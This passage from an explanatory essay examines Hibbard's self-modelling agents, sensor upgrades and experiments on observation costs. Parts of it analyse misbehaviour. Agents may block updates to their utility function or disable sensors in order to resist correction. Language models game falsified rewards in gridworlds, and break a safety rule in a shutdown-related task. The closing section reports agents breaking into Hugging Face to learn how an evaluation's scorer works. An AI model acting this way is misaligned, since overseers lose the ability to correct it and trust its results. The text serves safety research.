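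Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, added that the agent can learn from upgrades to other machines. Since it prefers short programs, it will favour a program that explains both their improvements and its own with a single rule. He also compared the design to DeepMind's Atari-playing system, which learned to estimate the value of its moves in video games.

The version in Hibbard's book adds an action that means "choose at random". Suppose the agent chooses heads or tails and wins 1 if its opponent fails to guess the choice. An opponent that can predict the agent perfectly always wins, so the agent's record shows a value of 0 for both heads and tails. A random choice wins half the time and, with $\gamma = 0.9$, is worth 5. In Hibbard's simulations of a similar game, agents gained memory when they won and lost it when they lost. Over a wide range of settings,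 one agent eventually took all the memory and the other never recovered, though more frequent random choices could keep the contest stable.

The random action requires two models. The environment receives only the action, with no information about whether the agent chose it at random, but the agent needs that information to learn the value of random choices. One model therefore predicts the next observation, and the other predicts the value that follows from an action and an observation.

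### When a new sensor changes the record

In the book, the sets of possible actions and observations can grow over time. When the set of observations grows, a mapping gives each old observation its own counterpart in the new set, so the agent can rewrite its history in terms of its new sensors. This partly overcomes a limitation of de Blanc's method, which requires an agent's possible observations to stay the same.

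Suppose the agent replaces a black-and-white camera with a colour one. If the mapping from old readings to new ones turns "bright" into "white", the rewritten history will record as white some objects that may have been yellow. The designer could instead add a reading that means "bright, colour unknown".

Scoring the upgrade raises another problem. In the 2015 version, the agent evaluates an action with the model it had just before acting. As in the gauge example, this keeps the agent from gaining by steering its own later beliefs. But after a camera upgrade, the agent has to use the old model to interpret colour readings, which were not in the data the model was learned from. If the model gives those readings a probability of 0, it provides no distribution over hidden states, and the agent can't compute the utility.

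One solution would be to convert the colour readings back to black and white for scoring. The scores would be less precise, but the old model could still detect improvements visible in black and white. The agent could keep using colour to choose its actions.

### A camera and the processor to go with it

The guessing example can show how an upgrade might enter the agent's estimates. The state is A with probability 0.7, and the agent's present sensor, which is 80% accurate, gives it a score of 0.80 per decision. A new camera would replace this sensor and be 95% accurate. However, it produces so much data that the present processor can interpret only 30% of the readings in time. For the other 70% of decisions, the agent has to guess A. Its score would be

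$$0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.775.$$

A faster processor could interpret every reading from the new camera, but it wouldn't improve the use of the old sensor.

| | Present processor | Faster processor |
|---|---|---|
| Present sensor | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| New camera | 0.775 | 0.95 |

Neither upgrade is worth making on its own, but together they add 0.15 per decision. So an agent's motive to extend observation can depend on whether it can also extend its computation.

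Suppose each installation takes one step, during which the agent earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, keeping its present hardware is worth 80 and installing both parts is worth $0.99^2 \times 95$, or about 93.1. With a factor of 0.9, the values are 8.0 and 7.7, so a less patient agent would keep its present hardware.

The agent can also account for the chance that an upgrade fails. If one installation in ten leaves it with no working sensor and a score of 0.7, the upgrade is worth about $0.9 \times 93.1 + 0.1 \times 68.6 = 90.7$ with the higher discount factor. The fourth step of Hibbard's method calculates this kind of average, but takes the probabilities from the learned program.

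The recorded value of a recent upgrade can be misleading. Suppose the agent has installed the camera and then the processor, both successfully. The formula gives these values for the decision to install the camera:

| Steps counted, including the two installations | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 56.4 |
| 10 | 75.2 |
| 14 | 80.6 |
| 100 | 92.0 |

For the first 13 steps, the recorded value is below the 80 the agent would get by carrying on as before. The formula scales up the early loss as if it would continue forever. If the agent treats every entry in its record alike, it may conclude that a successful upgrade was a mistake.

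*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a related design, AIQI, that avoids this problem. Like Hibbard's agent, AIQI predicts how well it will do after each action and takes the action with the best prediction. It calculates each past result over a fixed number of steps and records it only after all the rewards for those steps have arrived. If Hibbard's agent waited 100 steps in this way, the first value it recorded for the installation would be 92.0.

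Hibbard insists that the agent's program shouldn't require it to acquire resources. The agent should choose to do so only when it expects to gain utility, because a built-in requirement could make it take resources from people who need them. He would also give the agent functions for checking that new hardware calculates correctly, and let it learn when to use them.

### Upgrades the agent has never tried

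The agent's record contains no values for an upgrade it has never made or seen. As with the hammer, the agent prefers short programs, so it disfavors those that add a rule about something untried.

An agent can use past upgrades to estimate the effect of a new one that differs from them only in degree, such as another doubling of its memory after several earlier doublings. But its experience with cameras may be of little use in estimating the value of its first microphone. Hibbard suggests adding known physical, biological and economic processes to the programming language as ready-made functions. Programs that use these functions can be much shorter, which makes it easier for the agent to find a model that covers new situations.

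He also proposes three stages of training. First, an agent that takes no actions would learn a model of the world. Designers would then make the self-modelling agent carry out various upgrades, suffer damage and take steps to protect itself, so that it could learn how each affects its values. It would choose its own actions only in the third stage.

The agent could still draw the wrong conclusion from these trials if the designers tested the new camera and the faster processor separately. It would learn that the camera lowers its score and that the processor has no effect. The designers would have to test the two together, and ten possible upgrades can form 45 pairs and more than 1,000 combinations in all.

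Forced trials avoid a bias that can arise when the agent chooses when to use an upgrade. Suppose a better camera raises the score from 0.90 to 0.95 in clear weather and from 0.60 to 0.70 in storms. Suppose also that 90% of the agent's steps with the better camera are in storms, and 90% of its steps without it are in clear weather. The agent will average 0.725 with the better camera and 0.87 without it, even though the camera helps in both kinds of weather.

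A model that includes the weather can avoid this mistake. Hibbard's book starts with a simpler version in which the agent predicts values from actions alone, then adds observations so that the agent learns faster. Observations would also help the agent separate the effect of the camera from the effect of the storm. If the agent can't observe the weather, designers can get a fair comparison by running the trials at random times.

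### When the agent gains by blocking its own updates

A realistic agent protects its utility function even when its designers want to change it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues give two examples. If the original function is wrong, the agent has reason to resist correction. If the function is supposed to change as the agent learns more about what people value, the agent may modify itself to stop learning.

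Hibbard faces this problem because he wants the utility function to follow people's values as they change. Suppose people in a town now rate a quiet park 0.9 and a playground 0.4. Later, for reasons unrelated to the agent, many of them have children, and they rate the park 0.3 and the playground 0.9. If the agent updates its utility function and builds the playground, it scores 0.5 less per step by the original ratings than if it blocks the update and builds the park. An agent that judges by the original ratings would therefore have reason to block the update and to disable any sensor whose only use was to reveal that people's tastes had changed.

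This conflict arises if the agent scores every outcome by people's values at one time, while its definition keeps moving that time forward. Hibbard instead scores each past action by the values people held just before it. Because these values change over the history, he expects the agent to learn the procedure for updating them instead of a single fixed utility function. No step in its definition would then conflict with the actions it had learned to prefer.

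But an agent scored in this way could gain by changing people so that they were easier to please. Hibbard therefore adds a test. Let $R_i(n)$ be the value of everything that has happened since action $i$, as rated by people at time $n$. The test uses the difference

$$D_i(n) = R_i(n) - R_i(i-1).$$

This compares how people at time $n$ and people just before the action would rate the same events. In the strictest version, the action gets a value of 0 if the difference is positive at any later time. The other two versions use the average difference and its trend.

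The test doesn't establish what caused people's ratings to change. In the town, it gives the following results once tastes have changed:

| Agent's choice | What it builds | Earlier rating | Later rating | Difference | Recorded value per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the update | park | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| Allows the update | playground | 0.4 | 0.9 | +0.5 | 0 |

The agent gets a value of 0 for giving people what they now want, even though it hasn't influenced anyone's tastes. If its record ever included a successful block, it could learn that blocking is beneficial. Without the test, allowing the update would have a value of 0.4, which is still less than 0.9.

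Hibbard's design therefore seems to depend on the agent having no experience of blocking an update. He excludes actions that directly change the agent's program, but acknowledges that no simple filter could rule out every indirect way of changing it, such as building another machine to do it. He claims only that removing the inconsistency makes the agent less likely to alter its definition.

He also accepts that his earlier proposition doesn't protect this agent, because it can only approximate the best action, it doesn't evaluate its future policies one after another, it sometimes acts at random, and the environment can damage or alter it. He doubts that anyone could prove such an agent safe, so he proposes estimating the probability of failure and reducing it as far as possible.

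### Predictions that keep themselves true

An agent that predicts its own behaviour can get stuck in a habit. In the camera and processor example, with a discount factor of 0.99, suppose the agent has never upgraded anything and is certain that it never will. It values installing the camera at about 76.7, because it expects to keep the slow processor, and installing the processor at 79.2, because it expects to keep the old sensor. Doing nothing is worth 80, so it does nothing, and its prediction comes true. An agent that planned both upgrades would get 93.1.

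The agent gets stuck only if it is very sure of its own habits. If it saw even a 0.25% chance per step of buying the processor after installing the camera, installing the camera would look slightly better than doing nothing.

In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues studied Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own actions. To avoid AIXI's enormous search through future actions, Self-AIXI considers many policies that might describe its behaviour and weights them by how well they have predicted its past actions. It then takes the action that would be best if it behaved as predicted from then on. Each choice can improve on the predicted behaviour, and later predictions take the improvement into account.

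Catt and colleagues proved that the expected difference in performance between Self-AIXI and AIXI shrinks to zero if Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, this means that an action the agent normally avoids must not leave it much further below the best achievable value than the actions it normally takes. With a discount factor of 0.99, the shortfall may be at most about 1% larger.

The agent that never upgrades fails this condition. It falls short of the best achievable value by about 13.1 if it does nothing and by about 16.6 after installing the camera. Catt and colleagues expect the condition to hold for Self-AIXI except in unusual cases. In their experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

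Kim and Lee report that their proof technique removes the need for this condition. Their agent, AIQI, takes random actions at a fixed rate, which could eventually break the habit. If it had ten possible actions and acted at random 1% of the time, it would randomly try each action about once every 1,000 steps. Random actions are dangerous if some of them can destroy the agent, and a realistic agent might remove this randomness if it could.

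The proof for AIQI also requires that the predictions the agent considers include the true prediction of its future results. This is difficult because those results depend on the agent's actions, which depend on its predictions. Kim and Lee show that an oracle like the one in reflective AIXI can meet this requirement.

Neither Self-AIXI nor AIQI is designed to evaluate new sensors. Each agent has a fixed set of possible observations. If that set already includes a camera's readings, the agent can treat buying the camera as an ordinary action, but the agent's definition doesn't describe its hardware. Both agents also maximise a reward that arrives with their observations, so they could gain by falsifying that reward.

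*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published in November 2025, goes further by having the agent predict its observations and actions together, as parts of one universe that includes the agent itself. A model of that universe could in principle include the agent's camera, but the paper is mainly about how agents predict and cooperate with one another. For example, an agent playing against an exact copy of itself can expect the copy to make the same choice, so it has reason to cooperate.

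These agents treat their own choices as evidence about the rest of the world, which could distort their judgement of an upgrade. Suppose such an agent can't observe the weather but has usually installed a better camera during storms. Deciding to install the camera would then be evidence of a storm, and the agent might decide against installing it for that reason, even though the camera has no effect on the weather.

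## Experiments with agents that can gain or lose observations

The theory's ideal agents would need far too much computation to build, but simpler agents can face the same choices. In some experiments, an agent loses some reward each time it observes, which tests whether it observes only when the result could change its actions. In others, the agent can falsify its own observations.

### Agents that pay to look

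Nam, Fleming and Brunskill (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with State Observation Costs*, studied agents that choose at each step what to do and whether to look. Looking shows the agent the whole state without error but subtracts a fixed amount from its reward. An agent that doesn't look sees nothing and has to estimate the state from what it saw earlier. Looking doesn't change the world.

One test simulates patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Over five steps, the agent chooses among combinations of antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure and a ventilator. It earns 1 if the patient goes home, 0 if the patient dies and 0.25 for any other step. The most successful agent observed the patient at every step for its first 1,000 patients to learn how the illness behaves, and then planned when to observe. It averaged 0.754 when each observation reduced its reward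 by 0.1. An agent that kept observing at every step averaged 0.492, less than the 0.693 it could have earned by keeping every patient alive and in hospital.

These figures give a rough idea of how often the better agent looked. A return of 0.693 over five steps implies a discount factor of about 0.7, so the penalty for five looks reduced the return by about 0.28. Without that penalty, the agent that always looked would have averaged about 0.77. If this is close to the most a fully informed agent can get, the better agent probably looked less than once per patient. With the penalty halved, its average was 0.740. A smaller penalty can't hurt an ideal agent, but the drop is within the margin of error.

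Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023), in *Act-Then-Measure*, counted looks directly in a world simple enough to solve by hand. The agent's first move takes it to a good state with probability 0.8 and otherwise to a bad one. It can then end the run, which pays 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one, or go back and try again. Without looking, it should end the run at once and expect 0.8. If it pays $c$ to look after each attempt, it can go back whenever it finds itself in the bad state, and the value $V$ of this plan satisfies

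$$V = 0.8 + 0.2V - c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = 1 - 1.25c.$$

Looking is therefore worthwhile whenever the penalty for a look is below 0.16, and an agent that looks will do so 1.25 times per run on average. Krale and colleagues tested two versions of their own agent, along with a modified version of Nam and colleagues' method and an earlier method from *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020). The table shows the average number of looks per run after training.

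| Price of a look | Ideal agent | Krale and colleagues, basic version | Krale and colleagues, with simulated practice | Nam and colleagues | Bellinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 1.34 | 1.18 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 1.14 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

All the agents except Bellinger and colleagues' looked about as often as they should when the penalty for looking was lowest, and rarely or never when it was highest. At a penalty of 0.10, some stopped looking although it was still worthwhile. The gain from looking is only 0.075 at that penalty, so small errors in an agent's estimates can hide the benefit.

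Bellinger and colleagues' agent never chose to observe, whatever the penalty for observing, and Krale and colleagues explain why. After each step, the agent updates its estimates for acting with and without an observation, using the same reward and next state for both. The estimates then differ only by the penalty, so observing always ends up with the lower one. The calculation leaves out the benefit of being able to act differently after an observation. This does no harm in a deterministic world that the agent has learned, but in a world with chance events the agent can have good reason to observe and still never do it.

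Krale and colleagues also varied the amount of chance while still deducting 0.05 from the reward for each look. Their agent had to cross a frozen lake, a 16-square grid with holes in the ice, and earned 1 if it reached the goal. When every move worked as intended, it never looked. When each move had an even chance of carrying it two squares instead of one, the basic version looked 2.65 times per run and averaged 0.75, compared with about 0.4 for the two methods that didn't look. When the ice often sent it sideways, it looked only 0.76 times and earned almost nothing. Twenty looks would have cancelled the reward for reaching the goal, so looking more often may not have helped. More chance therefore doesn't always lead to more looking, because the agent also has to be able to use what it sees.

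Krale and colleagues programmed their agent to look whenever it estimated that the information was worth at least the reward it would lose by looking, so this experiment doesn't show that the motive to observe arises by itself. That estimate leaves out what a look adds to the agent's model, so they added a rule that makes the agent look the first 20 times it tries an action in a known state. Hibbard's training utility function has the same purpose as this rule.

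Krale and colleagues' agent also chooses its action before deciding whether to look, as if it will know the next state. It may therefore choose a slightly better route that requires looking at every step over one that requires no looking. They prove that this shortcut reduces the agent's return by at most the penalty for looking at every step. *MDPs with a State Sensing Cost* (2025) considers planning rather than learning in this kind of problem, for which Hansen proposed an approximate method in 1994.

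Agents with poor models may need to look even when nothing happens by chance. Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn (2023), in *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to balance a pole on a moving cart, among other tasks. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each step when it looked and 1.1 for each step when it didn't. One type of agent chose how many times to repeat an action before looking again, and it looked on 44% of steps. Another decided at every step whether to look, and it looked on 73%. In a task that involved swinging a jointed arm upwards, the first type looked on 69% of steps and the second on 49%.

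The cart and pole follow fixed laws once the run has started, so an agent with a perfect model and enough computing power would need to observe them only once. These agents had no such model. Without a new observation, the first could only repeat its last action, and the second relied on a short memory of what it had seen. An agent with limited abilities can therefore benefit from continuing to observe even when an ideal agent would not need to.

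### Paying for a sensor that shows only noise

In *To Measure or Not* (Baja, Kallenberg and Athanasiadis, 2025), an agent learned by trial and error when to fertilise a simulated field of winter wheat in the Netherlands and which crop measurements to buy. It had no formula for the value of information. It saw the weather and the crop's stage of development for free. One of the six measurements for sale was a random number unrelated to the crop, included as a control.

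The season lasted 47 weeks, and the agent could buy each measurement once a week. Prices were in kilograms of wheat. In the realistic scheme, leaf area and soil moisture cost 5 each, nitrogen uptake and soil nitrogen 20 each, biomass 25 and the random number 10. The table shows the average number of purchases per season and the median yield in tonnes per hectare.

| Price | Leaf area | Soil moisture | Nitrogen uptake | Biomass | Soil nitrogen | Random number | Yield |
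|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 23.9 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 24.2 | 26.9 | 23.5 | 7.86 |
| 10 each | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 7.59 |
| Realistic | 5.5 | 4.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 7.46 |
| 60 each | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 6.63 |

When measurements were free, the agent took each one, including the random number, in about half of the weeks. We would expect this from an indifferent agent, since it neither gains nor loses by reading a useless sensor. Anyone who judged its motives by its behaviour would have concluded that it valued the random number as much as the leaf area.

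At a price of 10, the agent's purchases fell from about 144 per season to about 11. It now bought the random number least, but still about once a season. In the realistic scheme, it bought the random number as rarely as biomass, which cost two and a half times as much. Baja and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent can tell which measurements are informative. The agent seems to have learned this only roughly, since at equal prices it bought soil nitrogen just 1.5 times a season on average, and these counts typically varied by about one purchase between years and training runs.

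The measurements improved decisions. An agent that saw all the crop data had a median yield of 7.86 tonnes, while one that saw only the weather and the stage of development had 7.21. The agent that paid 10 for each measurement produced 380 kilograms more than the agent with less data and spent about 107 kilograms' worth of wheat on measurements. The agents under all four price schemes learned to apply the maximum amount of fertiliser, so better information could only improve their timing. When measurements cost something, the agent typically began buying them near flowering, when the grain starts to form.

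### When looking does harm

In these experiments, observing affects the agent's score only through the penalty for doing it. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, studied agents whose observing also affects the world. Their example is HeartSteps, a programme that encourages people to be more active. Each day the agent decides whether to send a survey asking how committed the user is to being active, and whether to suggest a walk. Surveys help it choose when to make suggestions, but too many make the user less engaged, so later suggestions work less well.

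Gao and colleagues prove that the value of making an observation is the sum of its benefit to the present decision and its effect on the future. The theorem on free information guarantees that the benefit to the present decision is never negative, but the effect on the future can be. Suppose a survey improves today's decision by 0.10 but lowers the reward by 0.03 on each of the next five days. Without discounting, the survey's value is $0.10 - 0.15 = -0.05$, so the agent does better not to send it.

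Gao and colleagues tested this on 42 simulated users, each based on data from a real participant. An agent that sent a survey every day did best when surveys did no harm. When they did harm, it was best to send none or to send them selectively, depending on the size of the harm and on how much the user's commitment affected the value of a suggestion. Selective surveys helped most when the user's commitment could determine whether the agent should make a suggestion. They also ran a version in which the user's unprompted activity no longer indicated their commitment. The agent that sent no surveys then did much worse, because it had lost its other source of evidence.

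They also distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. An agent that is unsure only about how rewarding its actions are will look less often as it learns. If a hidden state keeps changing randomly, as in Hibbard's first world, the agent may need to keep looking even after it has learned the rules perfectly.

### How much of Hibbard's design these agents contain

In many of these experiments, the agent receives its reward whether or not it looks, so it gets some information about the state without looking and doesn't have to work out how well it is doing. Bellinger and colleagues (2023) object that an agent can't know its reward if it hasn't observed the outcome, so when their agent doesn't look, they give it only the bonus for not looking.

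Gao and colleagues have the agent estimate the reward instead. In HeartSteps, the reward is the user's commitment, which the agent can't observe without a survey. The agent keeps a set of possible hidden states $u_j$ with weights $w_j$ that add up to 1, and computes

$$\hat R = \sum_j w_j\, r(z, u_j),$$

where $z$ is the part of the state that the agent can see and $r$ is a reward function chosen by the designers. Hibbard's utility is the same kind of average over hidden states. The agent also learns the parameters of the model that produces the weights, so in this limited sense Gao and colleagues have built and tested a model-based utility function.

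None of the experiments in this section tests Hibbard's whole design, and these simulations leave out much of it. The designers of HeartSteps chose the model's form and which variable counts, so the agent never has to match a description to something in a program it has learned. The framework also assumes that surveys reveal the true state, and it gives the agent no way to falsify the answers. So the simulations test when such an agent should look, but not whether it would protect its sensors or refuse a delusion box.

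### The tomato-watering task

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the delusion box into a small game. An agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The agent earns reward for the number of plants that look watered. When it stands on a square with a bucket, all the plants look watered, even the dry ones. The game also keeps a hidden score based on the number of plants that really are watered.

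An agent that maximises the observed reward should go to the bucket and stay there. Of the plants that were watered when it arrived, about half would be dry after 23 steps, and about 22% would still be watered after 50. An agent with Hibbard's kind of utility function would lose utility there as the plants dried out, and the bucket would also stop the agent from seeing which ones needed water.

*AIXIjs*, from the same year, and the earlier simulation in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* also gave agents a way to falsify their reward. Those agents had information only about a small artificial world. Language models have much broader knowledge, which makes their behaviour on the same tasks harder to interpret.

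### Language models on the grids

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the gridworlds into text and tested four language models from 2025 on them. Each model played 100 runs of up to 50 steps. The prompt included the grid, the model's own identity on the grid and the available actions, but not the goal or the reward. The table shows the average scores for watering tomatoes and for a task in which the agent may be shut down on its way to a goal.

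| Model | Tomatoes, hidden score | Tomatoes, observed reward | Shutdown, hidden score | Shutdown, observed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 3.64 | 10.72 | −45.92 | −46.55 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.41 | 13.26 | −17.77 | −33.36 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 | 30.41 | −8.92 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 3.78 | 7.78 | 41.27 | −1.64 |

In the tomato task, three models earned more observed reward than their actual performance justified, which suggests that they used the bucket. Çağatan and Zhao estimate that the maximum observed reward is about 55, so even GPT-5-mini earned only about a quarter of what it could have by using the bucket fully. Qwen3-235B-Instruct gained nothing from falsified observations and had the highest hidden score, though this was only a third of the estimated maximum of 15.

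These scores don't show that any model preferred a false view of the tomatoes. A model that doesn't know the goal might step on an unfamiliar square to find out what it does, see that all the plants look watered and conclude that it has nothing left to do. It would get the same scores as a model that understood the deception and chose it.

Çağatan and Zhao also tested the effect of the prompt in another task, a boat race in which the agent should complete laps of a track. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without being told, so they conclude that the wording of the prompt is not the main reason for the failures. But this compares two different models, and the instruction closed more than half of the original gap between them. The models might therefore also behave differently in the tomato task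 if they knew that the plants needed water.

A good score on the shutdown task can be misleading. The hidden score is higher if the agent doesn't resist interruption, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27. When Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning, they found that it had mistaken the shutdown square for an object to collect, walked into it and concluded that it had picked the object up. The two GPT models scored badly on both measures, but this isn't evidence that they tried to avoid being shut down, because an agent that couldn't find its way to the goal would also score badly.

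In another task, the agent can take a shortcut through a dangerous area, and a supervisor is present in only some runs. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. They broke the safety rule but showed no sign of taking advantage of the supervisor's absence.

Training can also create habits that look like motives. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on four of the grids, not including the tomato task, and found that rewarding them directly widened the gap between observed reward and hidden score. They attribute this to the models settling on a strategy that earned some reward before discovering a safer one. If a model has never tried the safer strategy, its behavior doesn't show that it prefers the one it uses. Similarly, the incentive can't explain all of the grade inflation that Africa and Ting found.

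Outside such small test worlds, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to want mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. That understanding would be useful both to an agent that seeks reward and to one that values something in the world.

Behaviour alone does not show that a system has a model-based utility function. A reward learner can have reason to seek the same observations as an agent that values the state of the world, as long as its sensors are accurate and it can't tamper with them. Their motives differ once a delusion box is available, but an agent might also avoid the box because it doesn't understand it, or because its training penalised using it. Even an agent that understands the box and always refuses it could be using a suitable function of its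 whole history rather than a model-based one. Gao and colleagues published the formula for the HeartSteps reward, so we know that it depends on a model of the user. For a language model, researchers would need comparable evidence about how it makes its choices.
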